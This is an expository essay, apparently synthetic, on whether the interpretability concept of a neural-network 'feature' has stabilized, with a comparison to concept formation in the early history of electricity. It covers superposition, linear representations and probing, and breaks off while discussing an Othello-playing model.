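# Whether the Concept of a Feature in Neural Networks Has Stabilized

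## Activations, neurons and the first meanings of "feature"

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers describe those computations in terms of "features", but they have used the word for a property of an image, a single neuron, a direction in a vector space, an entry in a learned dictionary, a curved surface and a variable in an algorithm. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle found stable concepts emerging at the end of exploratory phases in the study of electricity. It is an open question whether the uses of "feature" are settling into one such concept, and whether the field needs one before it turns to theory.

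A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that a layer computes for one input are its activations. Together they form a vector, so a layer that computes 4,000 numbers maps each input to a point in a 4,000-dimensional activation space. A neuron is one coordinate of that space.

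A direction is a unit vector in activation space, and the dot product measures an activation along it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activation is (3, 4). Its dot product with the direction (1, 0) is 3, which is the value of the first neuron. Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8), which mixes both neurons, is 5. Neurons are therefore a small subset of the possible directions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that whether neurons deserve special attention depends on the layer. Where the network applies a ReLU to each coordinate separately, the individual coordinates matter to the computation, and the paper says such layers have a privileged basis. Other parts of the network lack one, such as the residual stream of a language model, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. One could rotate all its activations, undo the rotation in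 the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically.

Much of the evidence about what activations represent comes from probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from activations. To train one, a researcher runs thousands of labelled sentences through the network, records the activations of one layer and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates the height of this work to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because the researcher trained the probe and later parts of the network may not use the activations in the same way.

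An intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes an activation while the network runs, say by removing its component along one direction, and sees what changes in the output. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) uses probes to construct an "ablate" intervention, which tests whether a model uses the information, and a "correct" intervention, which bears on whether the model has misrepresented something.

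### Neurons as detectors

In its oldest use, the word "feature" means a property of the input, outside the network, such as a vertical edge or the colour red. A neuron detects a feature by becoming active when that property is present. Early observations fitted this well. Barez and colleagues recount how Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and the deeper ones more complex patterns, and how others over the next two years found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had already discussed in 1986 how a network can distribute a concept over many units.

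Curve detectors are the leading example of the neuron-by-neuron approach. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When they optimized an image to excite one of these neurons, they got curves. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the expected angle, and as they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family became active. They could identify a curve-detection algorithm in the incoming weights, and neurons for circles and spirals in later layers took the curve detectors as input. Finally, they used only their understanding of such a circuit to set all its weights by hand, and the copy behaved much like the original. Olah and colleagues concede that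 none of this fully excludes the possibility that something else also excites the neurons in rare cases, but it is hard to think of much more evidence one could ask for to show that a neuron detects a given property.

Other neurons in the same network respond to several different things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that Olah and colleagues obtained by optimization showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so a subtle shared visual trait does not explain the response. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues have since tightened the term to require that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and that interventions on those activations affect the behaviour associated with both.

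When one polysemantic neuron feeds another, nobody can read an algorithm from the weight between them. If each neuron has five meanings, that single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with only one meaning seem to be rare in language models. A feature can still be defined as a property of the input, but often no single neuron is dedicated to detecting it.

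### Superposition

One explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a network has to represent more properties than it has neurons. If each property has its own direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis, the network can still represent them all by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours and two neurons, in which red lies at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The first neuron's activation changes with all three colours and the second's with green and blue, so both neurons are polysemantic even though each colour has its own direction.

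Five features in a plane show the drawbacks better. Their directions, A to E, are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. If only A is active, at strength 1, the activation is the vector A. The reading is then 1 along A, about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along its neighbours B and E, and about −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees) along C and D. The false readings for the four inactive features are called interference. A threshold that subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero removes them, leaving only A, at 0.69.

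With more than one feature active, the result depends on which ones they are.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E | Left after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | A at 0.69 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | A and B, each at 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | B at 0.31 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

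Neighbouring features can be active together and both still be recovered. If A and C are active together, neither is detected, and B, which is absent, is detected instead. If all five are active, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if there were no features at all. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active. If each of the five is active on one input in ten, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 8 inputs in 100, compared with 81 in 100 if each is active on half of the inputs.

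Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that learned this arrangement. It compresses a list x of five numbers into two, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of the weight matrix W are the five feature directions, and b contains a learned constant for each feature, which acts as the threshold when negative. Each number in x was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and errors on some numbers were weighted more heavily than errors on others. When the numbers were rarely zero, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. At 80% zeros it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

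A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trace the difference to two terms in the training error. One falls when the model represents a feature, and the other rises with the square of the overlap between two features' directions. Without a ReLU, representing an extra feature never lowers the error by more than its overlaps raise it. With one, negative overlaps add no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. A negative b can also push small positive readings below zero, so the ReLU removes those too.

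A plane also has unusually little room for this. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle hold far more features than neurons, with overlaps much smaller than 0.31.

It is less certain how much of this applies to large networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what to generalize from their toy networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, as in 2024 work by Lecomte and others that the survey cites. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Finding interpretable entries this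 way does not prove superposition either, because methods of this type can find them when there is none.

Testing for superposition also poses a conceptual problem. Superposition means having more features than dimensions, so the test requires counting features. Elhage and colleagues could do this easily in the toy network because they had made the data and called each of the five input numbers a feature, but nobody has a list of features for a language model.

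### The definitions of 2022

Elhage and colleagues knew that they owed their readers a definition, and they weighed three.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. "Toy Models of Superposition" objects that this definition cannot distinguish "cat" and "car", which look like features, from "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of features. The definition also implies that neuron 4e:55 detects exactly one feature, because "cat face, car front or cat leg" is a function of the image. By the same reasoning, no neuron can be polysemantic.

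They also considered defining features as properties that humans can understand. All the examples that had motivated the word fit this definition. But if AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, relied on a chemical regularity that no chemist had yet noticed, one would still want to call that regularity a feature, and it would be strange if it became one only once a chemist understood it. Even so, the restriction to human concepts is hard to drop. Barez and colleagues state that a concept need not have a natural human description, but on the next page they introduce "feature" as a representation of a human-interpretable concept. Their formal definition omits this condition.

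Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Curves qualify, because curve detectors appear in many vision models. The properties mixed together in neuron 4e:55 might also qualify, if a larger network would give each of them its own neuron. The definition does not refer to human understanding, and it fits the observation that different networks learn similar things.

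They called the definition "slightly circular", but the problem seems more serious than that. InceptionV1 has a neuron for "cat face, car front or cat leg", which presumably doesn't count as a feature because InceptionV1 is not large enough. But the only sign that it is not large enough is that some of its neurons still respond to several features, and recognizing this requires already knowing what a single feature is. The definition is also incomplete. It refers to networks that nobody may ever train, and a larger network might learn different properties from the smaller one that a researcher wants to explain. It gives no procedure for finding a feature in that smaller network.

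Elhage and colleagues, who proposed the definition, wrote that they were not "overly attached" to it and that it was probably important not to settle on one too early. In a note, they cited a well-known book by Lakatos on how often researchers have to rethink their definitions. So in 2022, the people who did most to popularize the term openly treated the concept as unfinished.

### Content and vehicle

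Some of the confusion comes from using "feature" both for what a network represents and for the thing inside the network that represents it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the two with terms from the philosophy of mind. The first is the content, for example a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. The second is the vehicle, which might be a neuron or some other direction in activation space.

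Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for properties of the input and for parts of the network, sometimes within a few lines. Elhage and colleagues define features as properties of the input, then give the example that curve detectors "reliably occur across sufficiently sophisticated vision models, and so are a feature". But a curve detector is a neuron that responds to a property of the image, the curve. Iwan Williams (2024) collects this sentence and others like it in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the blog post in which he first applied the distinction to this literature. He also finds Olah and colleagues mixing the two meanings. They mostly treat features as parts of the network, connected by weights, but they also write of "dog related features, including heads", which are properties of the input.

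Williams and colleagues argue that the ambiguity matters because the two senses belong to different research questions. The question about content is whether a language model represents facts about real-world things or only statistics about words. The question about vehicles is whether training produces ones that line up with single neurons or with directions that span several neurons, and it could be answered without settling the question about content.

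The distinction between contents and vehicles also clarifies the claim of superposition, that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. If features are merely directions, the claim is trivial, because even a plane contains infinitely many directions. It has substance only if features are contents and the network uses a separate direction for each. Of the 2022 definitions, "any function of the input" and "any property that humans understand" describe contents without specifying a vehicle, while the preferred definition identifies the contents of one network by the vehicles of another, larger one.

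By 2026 usage had become somewhat tidier. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for the content and "feature" for the vehicle, which they define as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. But they also write that, under the superposition hypothesis, hidden states "encode more features than they have dimensions", where "features" more naturally means contents.

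A commenter on Williams's blog post thought that the confusion between features inside and outside the network was easier to tolerate. The commenter saw a subtler confusion between features that researchers find from the local statistics of activations and features that they find from their effect on the whole computation. Probes provide evidence of local statistics, while interventions test for effects on the computation, and a direction can pass one test and fail the other.

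## What it takes for a scientific concept to stabilize

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues thought it was too early to settle on a definition of "feature". Steinle's work on the history of electricity gives some idea of what a field looks like at that stage and how it moves on. The physicists he studied could produce their effects reliably but lacked the concepts to describe them in general terms.

### Experiments without a theory

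For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science saw testing theories as the only important role of experiments. In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) described a different kind of experiment, which he called exploratory. Researchers typically turn to it when they have no theory of a phenomenon, and sometimes no conceptual framework for describing it. Beauchemin and Staley note that Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent independently introduced the same term in the 1990s.

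The guidelines of exploratory experimentation are to vary as many conditions as possible, find out which ones the effect requires, which only modify it and which make no difference, and then state the findings as general rules. Sometimes the last step fails because the available concepts lump together cases that behave differently. The researcher then has to try new concepts and chooses among them mainly by whether they allow general rules. Panoutsopoulos (2019), in *The Culture of Exploratory Experimentation at CERN and the Future Colliders*, quotes Steinle's requirement that the instruments allow "a great range of variations" and leave room for unexpected outcomes.

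In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, Steinle (2016) distinguishes concepts from empirical laws and theories. Sorting effects into electrical and magnetic ones by their observed characteristics involves concepts, while proposing a hidden emanation behind them involves theory. Steinle argues that the distinction matters because testing a hypothesis requires a reliable language for formulating it, designing the experiment and assessing the result.

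A formative period, as he calls it, is a phase in which researchers are still building that language. Its concepts are provisional, and experiments can support or undermine them. If the concepts stabilize, researchers then use them to frame new questions, and the concepts are "no longer subject to revision".

### Dufay's two electricities

Charles Dufay, a chemist at the Paris Academy of Sciences, began studying electricity in the early 1730s. At the time, the word "electricity" meant only the power of rubbed glass or amber to attract small objects. A few people had also reported repulsion. Otto von Guericke, for instance, had seen a rubbed ball of sulphur repel a feather. Others suspected that in such cases neighbouring bodies were attracting the object.

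Dufay summarized a year of experiments in a letter of December 1733, which the Royal Society published in English as *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay*. In some of them, he tested the English experimenter Stephen Gray's claim that electrical attraction depends on colour. Dufay hung up nine silk ribbons of equal size, one black, one white and seven in the colours of the spectrum, and brought a rubbed glass tube near them. The tube attracted the black ribbon first, then the white one, and the red one last. But when he wetted the ribbons, the tube attracted them all equally, and when he warmed them, it no longer attracted the black and white ones first. He also projected the colours of a prism onto white gauze and found no differences in attraction. He concluded that the substances in the dyes had caused the effect, rather than the colours themselves.

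Repulsion was harder to explain. Dufay first found that an electrified body attracts bodies that are not electrified, and repels them once they have become electrified by touching it or coming close to it. An electrified glass tube, for example, attracts a piece of gold leaf, electrifies it and then repels it. If the leaf touches something else and loses its electricity, the tube attracts it again. This rule explained many puzzling observations, but it applied only to pairs in which one body had electrified the other.

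In the decisive experiment, Dufay brought a third electrified body near a piece of gold leaf while it floated above the glass tube. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a resin, attracted it, which disconcerted him greatly. If we speak of only one electricity, both trials have the same description, an electrified body approaching an electrified leaf, so a general rule would have to give the same result for both.

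Dufay proposed that there are two electricities. Glass, rock crystal, wool and animal hair acquire the one he named vitreous, and amber, copal, silk and paper acquire the resinous one. Bodies with the same electricity repel each other, and bodies with different electricities attract. Two silk ribbons therefore repel each other, as do two woollen threads, but wool and silk attract. Twenty materials form 210 pairs, counting each material with itself. Labelling each material as vitreous or resinous takes 20 labels and replaces a record of 210 separate results, which would not have helped with a twenty-first material.

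The earlier rule turned out to be a special case. A body that the tube electrifies takes on the tube's kind of electricity, so the tube repels it. Dufay checked this with a ball of ivory or wood. The ball repelled whatever the tube repelled when he electrified it with the glass tube, but had the opposite effects when he used gum-lac, another resin.

His letter also gives a procedure for classifying new cases. One electrifies a silk thread, which is resinous, and holds it near the electrified body. If the body attracts the thread, it is vitreous, and if it repels the thread, it is resinous. Dufay warned that the thread and the body must both be strongly electrified, because a weakly electrified body is attracted even by one of its own kind. He added that he had several other methods.

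Textbook writers soon adopted the distinction. Pieter van Musschenbroek presented it in 1739 as something learned from experience, and Johann Gabriel Doppelmayr included it in his definition of electricity in 1744. Whewell, in *Laws of Electric Phenomena*, a nineteenth-century history, thought that the discovery had attracted less attention than it deserved. He may still have been right, since the textbooks show only that people accepted the distinction.

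The theory of electricity remained unsettled for much longer. In the 1750s Benjamin Franklin explained the two electricities as an excess or a deficit of a single fluid, and called them positive and negative. Others preferred a theory of two fluids. Both sides accepted that there were two opposite electrical states, and their dispute over how to explain them depended on that agreement.

Only part of Dufay's proposal lasted. He thought the material alone determined which electricity a body acquires by rubbing, but John Canton found in the 1750s that roughened glass can acquire either, depending on what one rubs it with. Physicists kept the two kinds of electricity and the rule of attraction and repulsion, but they had to revise the classification of materials that had given the two kinds their names. The names survived for a while. Wilson, in *Experiments on the Tourmalin*, still wrote of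 "the vitreous and resinous electricities, as they are called".

### A battery, a wire and a needle

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery deflects a compass needle. *HC Oersted og opdagelsen af elektromagnetismen*, a Danish history of the discovery, quotes an account of his first attempt that mentions the "extreme feebleness and seeming confusion of the phenomena". When François Arago reported the effect to the Paris Academy on September 4, his colleagues did not believe it. A week later he repeated the experiment in front of them, and according to an IEEE history, nobody could dispute it after that.

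Other researchers replicated the effect easily but struggled to describe it. They were used to forces that attract or repel, but the needle turned sideways rather than moving towards the wire or away from it, and the direction depended on the arrangement. If the wire runs above the needle and the current flows north, the needle's north pole turns west. If the wire runs below the needle, the pole turns east. Reversing the current reverses both results, and a vertical wire requires another set of descriptions. According to Steinle, reports often needed half a page to describe the positions of a battery, a wire and a needle using compass points, and the description applied only to that one experiment.

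André-Marie Ampère, a mathematician at the Academy, combined the results into one rule. He imagined an observer lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current flowing from feet to head. The north pole always turns to the observer's left. If a northward current runs above the needle, the observer lies face down with the head to the north, so left is west. If it runs below the needle, the observer lies face up, so left is east. The rule also works for a vertical wire, and it can be stated without compass points or the experimenter's position.

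In 1820 it was not obvious that an electric current has a direction. Blondel and Benseghir (2017) argue that the concept of electric current took shape only after Ørsted's discovery. In the experiment they consider crucial, Ampère placed one compass above the battery and another above the connecting wire. The results supported a new quantity that was the same in both parts of the circuit and had only a direction and an intensity. On September 18 he told the Academy that he had reduced Ørsted's phenomena to "two general facts" (summary reproduced in *Magnetic Forces and their Work*).

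Earlier historians overlooked this exploratory phase, which lasted only about three weeks. Steinle reconstructed it from unpublished manuscripts and blames the oversight partly on how Ampère later described his work. In *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, Hofmann (2026) accepts the exploratory experiments as one reason for Ampère's speed, alongside Ampère's metaphysical views and his position outside the dominant school of French physics. Hofmann adds that the discovery came at an unusually calm time in Ampère's life. Exploration was probably necessary for the new concepts, but other people had access to the same effect and did not arrive at them.

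### Four tests

The following four tests for stability are an interpretation of Steinle's account, supplemented with ideas from the philosophical literature on robustness. Steinle does not offer a checklist, and none of the philosophers concerned proposed these four tests as a set.

1. Researchers use the concept to frame questions without revising it.
2. They can state results with it without describing the particular set-up.
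3. Researchers who work independently of one another sort cases alike.
4. The concept survives a change of instrument.

The test about framing questions is close to Steinle's own description of a stabilized concept. The test about set-ups is an inference from his text. If researchers needed half-page descriptions of battery, wire and needle because they lacked the right concepts, then being able to do without such descriptions is a sign that they have those concepts.

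The test about instruments comes from work on robustness. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that detecting something in several independent ways gives us good reason to think it is real. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking gave the well-known example of small dense bodies in blood platelets, which show up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, although the two rely on different physics. It would be a strange coincidence if both instruments produced the same illusion in the same places. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of producing a particular illusion, both would produce it only one time in a hundred. But if the illusion came from something they shared, such as the preparation of the sample, the chance could still be one in ten. Wimsatt therefore stressed that methods that look independent may share a source of error.

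The same reasoning applies to agreement between researchers, which is weaker evidence if they all learned from the same teacher or use the same software. Agreement also requires a procedure that others can follow, such as Dufay's silk thread test.

The distinction between the two electricities does well on all four tests. Franklin and his opponents used it to frame their dispute. The rule "like repels like" does not refer to any apparatus. Others could use the silk thread to sort new bodies, provided that they electrified the bodies strongly enough. The distinction remained useful when experimenters replaced the hand-rubbed tube with machines that spun a glass globe.

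A concept can also go unrevised for bad reasons. Hacking argued in 1988 that mature laboratory sciences are stable partly because researchers have adjusted their theories, instruments and methods of analysis to fit one another. The physician Ludwik Fleck made a related point in 1935, in a passage that Steinle (2002) quotes at the start of *Challenging Established Concepts*. Fleck wrote that as a field matures, its experiments become better defined but also depend on a system of earlier experiments and decisions that researchers eventually stop noticing. If every instrument in a field presupposes a concept, agreement among those instruments is poor evidence for it. The test about instruments therefore requires at least one instrument that researchers did not design around the concept.

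Researchers can also apply some of these tests sooner than others. Steinle's own criterion, that a concept escapes revision, can be judged only years later, which makes it awkward for a field that is still changing. Researchers can check much sooner whether results depend on the set-up, whether they agree with one another, and whether a second instrument gives the same result.

A concept that has gone unrevised for years may still be revised. William Gilbert separated electrical from magnetic effects in 1600, which Steinle counts as another achievement of a formative period. Researchers then used the idea of a single electricity for more than 130 years, mainly to ask which materials had it, until Dufay divided it in two. Attraction and repulsion had served physics well until Ørsted's needle experiment, and caloric guided research on heat for decades before physicists abandoned it. "No longer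 subject to revision" is best understood as a description of how researchers treat a concept during some period, because an unexpected result can always reopen it.

### Stable for whom?

Steinle's account might suggest that a discovery leads, after some confusion, to one new set of concepts. Ørsted's led to two.

After his first weeks of exploration, Ampère set out to explain all the phenomena by forces between infinitesimally short pieces of current. The law that he eventually reached, as Hofmann gives it, sets the force between two such pieces in proportion to

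(i ds · i′ ds′ / r²) (sin α sin β cos γ − ½ cos α cos β).

Here i and i′ are the current strengths, ds and ds′ the lengths of the pieces, and r the distance between them. The pieces make angles α and β with the line joining them, and γ is the angle between the two planes that each contain this line and one of the pieces. A positive value means attraction. For two parallel pieces side by side, with currents in the same direction, the second bracket equals 1, so they attract. Reversing one current makes it −1, so they repel. If the pieces lie one behind the other on the same line, with currents in the same direction, it equals −½, so they repel half as strongly. The force always acts at a distance along the line between the pieces, so Ampère had brought electromagnetism back to attraction and repulsion, now between currents.

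Michael Faraday, then a laboratory assistant at the Royal Institution in London, started about a year later, when there was already a large literature to survey. He soon found that a wire carrying a current can revolve continuously around the pole of a magnet. He was looking for a simple case to which he could reduce the others, and he chose this rotation, treating the apparent attractions and repulsions as complicated results of it. His central concept became the line of force. In his account, electrical and magnetic effects came from the interactions of these lines with one another and with matter, and nothing acted at a distance.

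Ampère and Faraday worked on the same phenomena, and each knew at least some of the other's work. Both experimented intensively, and Steinle finds that they used broadly similar methods while forming their concepts. Yet Faraday treated as derivative what Ampère considered elementary. By mid-century, the two theories rested on such different concepts that physicists could not compare them directly.

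Both schemes were stable for the people who used them. Wilhelm Weber extended Ampère's in 1846 to cover induction, the production of a current by a changing magnetic influence. *Electromagnetism Without Fields* (Bucci, 2020) describes the result as a coherent and mathematically sound theory of all the electromagnetic phenomena then known. Faraday used his own concepts for decades, on subjects from electrochemistry to the effect of magnetism on light, but most contemporaries who knew of Faraday's concepts found them almost unintelligible. That began to change only in the late 1850s, when James Clerk Maxwell started to put them into mathematical form. Physicists then argued over the two approaches for much of the rest of the century.

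Faraday's lines of force did well on some of the four tests. They framed his questions without revision and applied to an enormous range of set-ups. They did badly on agreement between independent researchers, because for a long time hardly anyone else used them. Ampère's current elements had more users, but they all belonged to one tradition. Anyone who calls a concept stable therefore has to say for which group of researchers, since Faraday's own use of lines of force, however consistent, could not have made them a stable concept of physics.

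A claim that a concept has stabilized has to specify how much of the description is stable. Followers of Ampère and of Faraday could agree that a circuit must be closed, which way the current flows and which way the needle will turn. They disagreed about which effects were elementary and what carried the action from one body to another. They shared settled concepts for reporting an experiment, but each camp had settled on its own concepts for analysing it. Electromagnetism would therefore look settled by the early 1820s if only the agreed reports counted, but unsettled for several more decades if agreement on the analysis were also required.

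### Exploration after stabilization

Exploratory experiments may be typical of periods without reliable concepts, but they also occur after concepts have stabilized. After Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller discovered high-temperature superconductivity in 1986, many laboratories systematically varied the composition of materials to see what affected it. The available theory gave them little help. Their work was exploratory in Steinle's sense, but it did not require revising the concepts of temperature or electrical resistance.

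Particle physics is a larger example, in which Panoutsopoulos describes the Standard Model, the present theory of elementary particles, emerging from a "zoo" of new particles produced by decades of exploratory experiments. He argues that exploration continued once that theory was well established. The planners of the Large Hadron Collider, who met at workshops between 1984 and 1990, mainly wanted to reach phenomena beyond the theory and did not agree on what those would be. Panoutsopoulos is defending plans for another collider, so he has a reason to stress exploration over testing predictions, but he supports the point with the planners' own reports. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, studies exploratory experiments on the toxicity of very small particles and finds several forms, which differ partly in how researchers vary the conditions.

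Once a concept stabilizes, researchers stop revising it, but they can still use it to explore, and their exploration may produce further concepts. In the late 1960s, for example, physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center scattered electrons off protons in experiments that Panoutsopoulos counts as exploratory. They described the electrons in the established terms of charge, energy and momentum, and the results led them to quarks.

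How researchers treat a result that does not fit is better evidence of whether a field's central concept has settled than how many exploratory experiments they run. Neither a large number of such experiments nor a decline in their number shows whether the concept has settled. Researchers who varied the composition of superconductors recorded a surprising material as a new fact about resistance, whereas Dufay changed what he meant by "electricity" when copal attracted the gold leaf.

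## A feature as a direction in activation space

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, a wording that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022. If a language model represents positive sentiment this way, its activations lie further along a particular direction the more positive the text is. A researcher could then measure sentiment by taking the dot product of an activation with that direction, and change it by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation.

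*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that a feature is a direction to 2013 work by Mikolov and others, who found that the word vectors a language model had learned roughly obeyed arithmetic. For example, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". The result depended on the test, however. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

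### All features or only some

The 2022 wording does not specify how many features it covers. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished two readings, which Lee and colleagues adopt. In the strong form, directions represent all the features a network uses, and in the weak form, they represent some of those features.

Smith mainly criticized what he called the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong form with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If both were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe what a network computes. But either could be true without the other. A network might count how often it has repeated some internal step and store the count along a direction. That would fit the strong form, but nobody could understand the direction by comparing it only with the network's inputs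 and outputs. Smith thought there was good evidence for the weak form but that the strong form was speculative.

### Three meanings of "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) identifies three things researchers could mean when they call a concept linear. It defines each meaning for concepts with two contrasting values, such as male and female.

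- **Subspace:** the differences between the vectors of paired words, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept off the activation, for example whether the next word will be English or French.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activation changes the concept, so that after "He is the" the model expects "queen" instead of "king".

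They then showed how the three fit together at the last layer of a language model. There the model has one vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each possible next word, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). It follows that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king).

The difference between two word vectors, which the subspace version describes, is therefore also a probe for the log-odds of one word against the other.

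Adding the same difference to λ may still change other concepts. Suppose the difference for gender (male to female) is (1, 0) and the one for language (English to French) is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises the log-odds of a female word by 1, but also those of a French word by 1. To change gender alone, one has to add (1, −1), so the vector for changing gender differs from the one for reading it.

Park and colleagues solve this with a change of coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as replacing each γ with A(γ − γ₀) and each λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is an invertible matrix and γ₀ a constant vector. For a given text, this shifts every word's dot product by the same amount, so the model's predictions do not change. In the example, a matrix that maps (x, y) to (x − y, y) turns the differences for gender and language into (1, 0) and (0, 1).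 The corresponding change to λ turns the steering vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), so the same vector can now be used both to read and to change gender. Measuring angles and lengths in such coordinates is equivalent to using what Park and colleagues call the causal inner product, which they choose so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular.

Researchers experimenting with Meta's Llama 2 found linear representations of concepts including gender, plurality, translation and the relation between a country and its capital. They did not find one for the relation between a whole and its parts, as Lee and colleagues note.

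The derivation applies only to the last layer, because that is the only place where the model compares an activation directly with word vectors. Most of the experimental evidence comes from earlier layers. In studies of sentiment and political perspective, for instance, probes and steering vectors work best around the middle of the network, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. They also warn against citing the theorem to justify probing the middle layers, a use that goes beyond what Park and colleagues proved.

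Reading a feature with a probe differs from adding it with a steering vector at every layer, though. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the two look alike on a computer because both are lists with one number per dimension. But if the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A to change coordinates, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Comparing the two requires choosing an inner product, and researchers often make the comparison without mentioning that choice.

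Yao and colleagues find a related shift in a well-known result about directions. In 2024, Arditi and others subtracted one average activation from another to get a vector for refusal, meaning a chatbot declining to answer. In one experiment, they added the vector at its original length. In another, they removed each activation's component along the vector, an operation that doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both interventions worked, and they took the two together as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but think the conclusion is stronger than either establishes, because the first experiment concerns a displacement of a certain size and the second concerns only a line. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims.

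### Storing a feature and reading it out

Elhage and colleagues assumed that if a layer represents a feature linearly, the next layer can easily read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that these are separate claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where z_i is the value of feature i and a_i its representation vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with f comes within a small error ε of z_i. The reading for feature i contains the term z_j(b_i · a_j) for every other feature j, so b_i has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the others. It does not have to point the same way as a_i.

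Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for cats and one for happiness. Suppose their representation vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With the cat vector itself as the probe, a happy text with no cats gets a cat reading of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for cats and 0 for happiness, and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Both features can therefore be read perfectly even though their representation vectors overlap, but each probe lies about 37 degrees from its own feature's vector. So "the direction" of happiness could mean either the vector the network writes or the probe a later layer would need to read the feature.

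The five features that form a pentagon in a plane are represented linearly but are not linearly accessible. No set of five linear probes can read all the features correctly, because two neurons' activations cannot determine five independent values.

Garg and colleagues also calculate how many neurons a layer needs for its features to be linearly accessible. Suppose the layer stores m features, at most k of which are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough, by a classical result on recovering sparse signals. With linear probes, the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, and on the order of k² log m are enough. Doubling the number of features active together therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second. Adding a threshold to the probes does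 not reduce the number needed by much. With either linear or unrestricted decoding, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so superposition remains possible when features must be linearly accessible, provided few are active at a time.

### The Othello board

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and others trained a small language model on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could still read the state of the board from its activations with non-linear probes, but linear probes did poorly, so the model seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

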